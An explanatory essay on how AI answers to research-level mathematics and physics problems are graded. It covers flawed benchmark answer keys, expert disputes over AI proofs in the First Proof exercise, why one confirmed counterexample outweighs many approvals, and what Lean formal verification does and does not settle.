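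The formula also requires k and a, which can't be determined from the rate of agreement alone, so somebody has to check the disagreements. There are fewer to check as systems improve. But checking them can only raise a system's score, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong key isn't a disagreement and still counts as correct.

### Auditing the answer keys

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. For three benchmarks made up largely of existing exercises and exam questions, the auditors examined 152 cases in which every attempt by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. Only four were real mistakes by the model, and the other 148 came from faulty questions, reference answers or marking. In one case, an automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer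 was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

These faults affect scores in different ways. On PRISM-Physics, one of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol's average number of correct answers rose from 13 out of 100 to about 70 out of the 74 questions the auditors kept. Most of that increase must have come from better marking, since removing questions can't add correct answers.

The model's score on HLE-Physics, a set of questions written by experts, rose from 47% to 79% entirely because questions were removed. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to 91.

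Removing a question that has no correct answer is fair, but the audit of HLE-Physics covered only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed. Any flawed questions where the model's answer matched a wrong answer key stayed in, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

### First Proof

A proof is harder to mark than a numerical answer because it can fail at any step. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research problems that they had solved but not yet published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try the problems with AI for about a week before the official solutions came out. The organisers did not grade the submissions, so the verdicts came from the developers, the experts they consulted and public discussion.

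In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI reports that it initially believed its proof for Problem 2 was probably correct, but concluded that the proof was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought that at least five of its other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

The organisers' commentary on Problem 2 covered proofs from their own tests of public AI models, not OpenAI's submission. In the best of these proofs, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro tried to show that an integral was not zero by choosing a function that would make the expression inside it constant. Paul Nelson, who had set the problem, pointed out that this generally fails even in the simplest case, where n = 1. Any reader with the right background can check that objection without trusting Nelson's judgement of the rest of the proof.

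Google DeepMind tested two versions of Aletheia, its AI agent for mathematics, and asked at least two mathematicians to assess the results for each problem. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) rate one of Aletheia's two proofs for Problem 7 "Critically Flawed". An automated review had classified an earlier draft of this proof as fixable and produced the revised version that the mathematicians rejected.

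The flawed proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. If a symmetry pairs every point of a finite shape with another point, the shape's Euler characteristic is twice that of the shape made by merging the pairs. The rule can fail for infinite shapes. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, gave an example in which both shapes have an Euler characteristic of 1.

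Google became less certain of its verdict on Problem 8 but did not reverse it. Three outside specialists had judged Aletheia's proof correct before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had reservations. The team asked more people, and in the end five out of seven considered the proof correct and none said it contained an error.

### Why one error can outweigh nine approvals

An evaluator who approves a proof has looked for a mistake and not found one, while one who rejects it may have found a mistake that the others missed or may just be unconvinced. A vote counts both kinds of rejection equally, although they are very different evidence.

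Suppose reviewers judge independently, each approving 90% of sound proofs and 70% of subtly flawed ones, and a proof starts with even odds of being sound. Nine reviewers approve it, and the tenth rejects it without giving a reason. The nine approvals multiply the odds by (0.9/0.7)⁹, or about 9.6, and the rejection divides them by 3. The proof still has a 76% chance of being sound.

Suppose the vote is again nine to one, but this time the tenth reviewer presents a counterexample to a step that the proof needs, and other mathematicians confirm it. Perhaps this happens with 30% of flawed proofs but also, because people sometimes make mistakes when checking, with one sound proof in 1,000. The confirmed counterexample then divides the odds that the proof is sound by 300, and the probability that it is sound falls to 3%.

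It would take 23 approvals to bring the odds back to even, and the other nine reviewers would probably change their verdicts once they saw the counterexample. A panel should therefore check a specific objection before it counts votes. If the objection is correct, the proof fails as written, however many people approved it. If the objection is wrong, the panel can disregard it, which a unanimity rule would not allow.

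Checking an error is often much easier than finding it. For a second set of ten problems, in June 2026, the organisers recruited 30 expert referees and graded the proofs formally. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about four-dimensional rectangles that had two false inequalities on its first page. A referee noticed that multiplying every length by c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Doubling the lengths therefore makes the left sides 16 times as large and the right sides 32 times as large, so the inequalities can't hold at every size.

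Another proof cited a theorem as true everywhere when it was true only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows for negligible exceptions. According to the organisers, a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. But once a referee has pointed it out, others can compare the proof with the theorem it cites.

A proof can contain a fatal error and still have a true conclusion. In the organisers' own tests on Problem 8 in February, one AI proof assumed that the regions around a surface's edges and corners could be kept separate, although every edge ends at a corner. Mohammed Abouzaid, who had set the problem, thought the errors in the AI proofs could be repaired with a lot of extra calculation.

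Whether a repairable proof passes depends on the grading standard. In the second round, a proof with a gap could pass with minor revisions only if the referee trusted a competent mathematician to fix the gap without further review.

A reference solution can also be correct but worse than the AI system's. Tammy Kolda, who set Problem 10 in February, judged the best AI answer from the organisers' tests "better than the solution I provided" because it needed less computation. A grader who looked only for the steps in Kolda's solution might have marked the AI answer down. Kolda later found the AI answer's main idea in an existing paper, which the answer had not cited.

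### When nobody can show an error

The dispute over Google's proof for Problem 8 was about missing detail. The proof smoothed a surface near its corners and then had to extend the smoothing along its edges. The critics thought this extension needed more explanation, while most of the other experts considered the proof acceptable despite some vague passages. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about what counts as publishable after minor revisions.

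Somebody could have written out the disputed step in full to see whether it worked. Collecting more votes couldn't supply the missing argument. The team had decided not to ask Aletheia for clarification, to keep human help out of the test. The objection deserved an answer, because the organisers had found real errors at a similar point in other AI proofs.

Referees faced the same difficulty in the second round. One proof relied on a supposedly known fact that was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. Like the psychiatrists who disagreed over disclaimers, they could not calculate how strict to be.

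Specific objections can be mistaken too. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that Problem 7 relied on an unstated convention that the groups in question are "linear", though not all such groups are. An AI checker that doesn't know the convention may report an error in a valid proof, so it matters that someone checks the objection as well.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

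Mathematicians can avoid disputes about missing steps by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, nobody needs to vote on whether it is valid. Formal checking can also expose human mistakes. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* mentions that Joseph Tooby-Smith found an error in the physics literature while formalising a published result in Lean.

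People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Problem 2 of the February set required a single function that would work in every case, but some AI attempts constructed a different function for each case. Lean would accept a valid proof of this easier statement, so a person would have to notice that the statement was not the one the problem required.

Some requirements are hard to formalise. Problem 3 asked for a "nontrivial" random process that would settle into a particular pattern of probabilities. AI models proposed a standard recipe that works for any pattern by building the desired probabilities into the process. Lauren Williams, who had set the problem, considered this trivial, and the question's wording had ruled it out. The recipe would have satisfied a Lean version of the problem that omitted this condition.

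Answers to the wrong question can be very common. According to a summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Google's team ran its AI system Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Human graders found 63 of its solutions technically correct, but only 13 of these meaningfully addressed the intended problem. Formally checking the steps would not have exposed the other 50, so specialists need to review the statement and its definitions even when a computer can check the proof.

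A formal proof may also be difficult for people to learn from. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a readable account of a Lean proof found by the AI system Aristotle. It was written, with substantial help from ChatGPT, because the formal version gave confidence that the result was correct but was hard to understand.

Lean also does not check whether a proof credits earlier work. In the second round of First Proof, referees found an AI proof about Möbius bands mathematically correct, but parts of it followed a paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line, even using the same labels, without citing it. The referees asked for minor revisions, although the organisers noted that a journal would probably have rejected the same paper from a human author.
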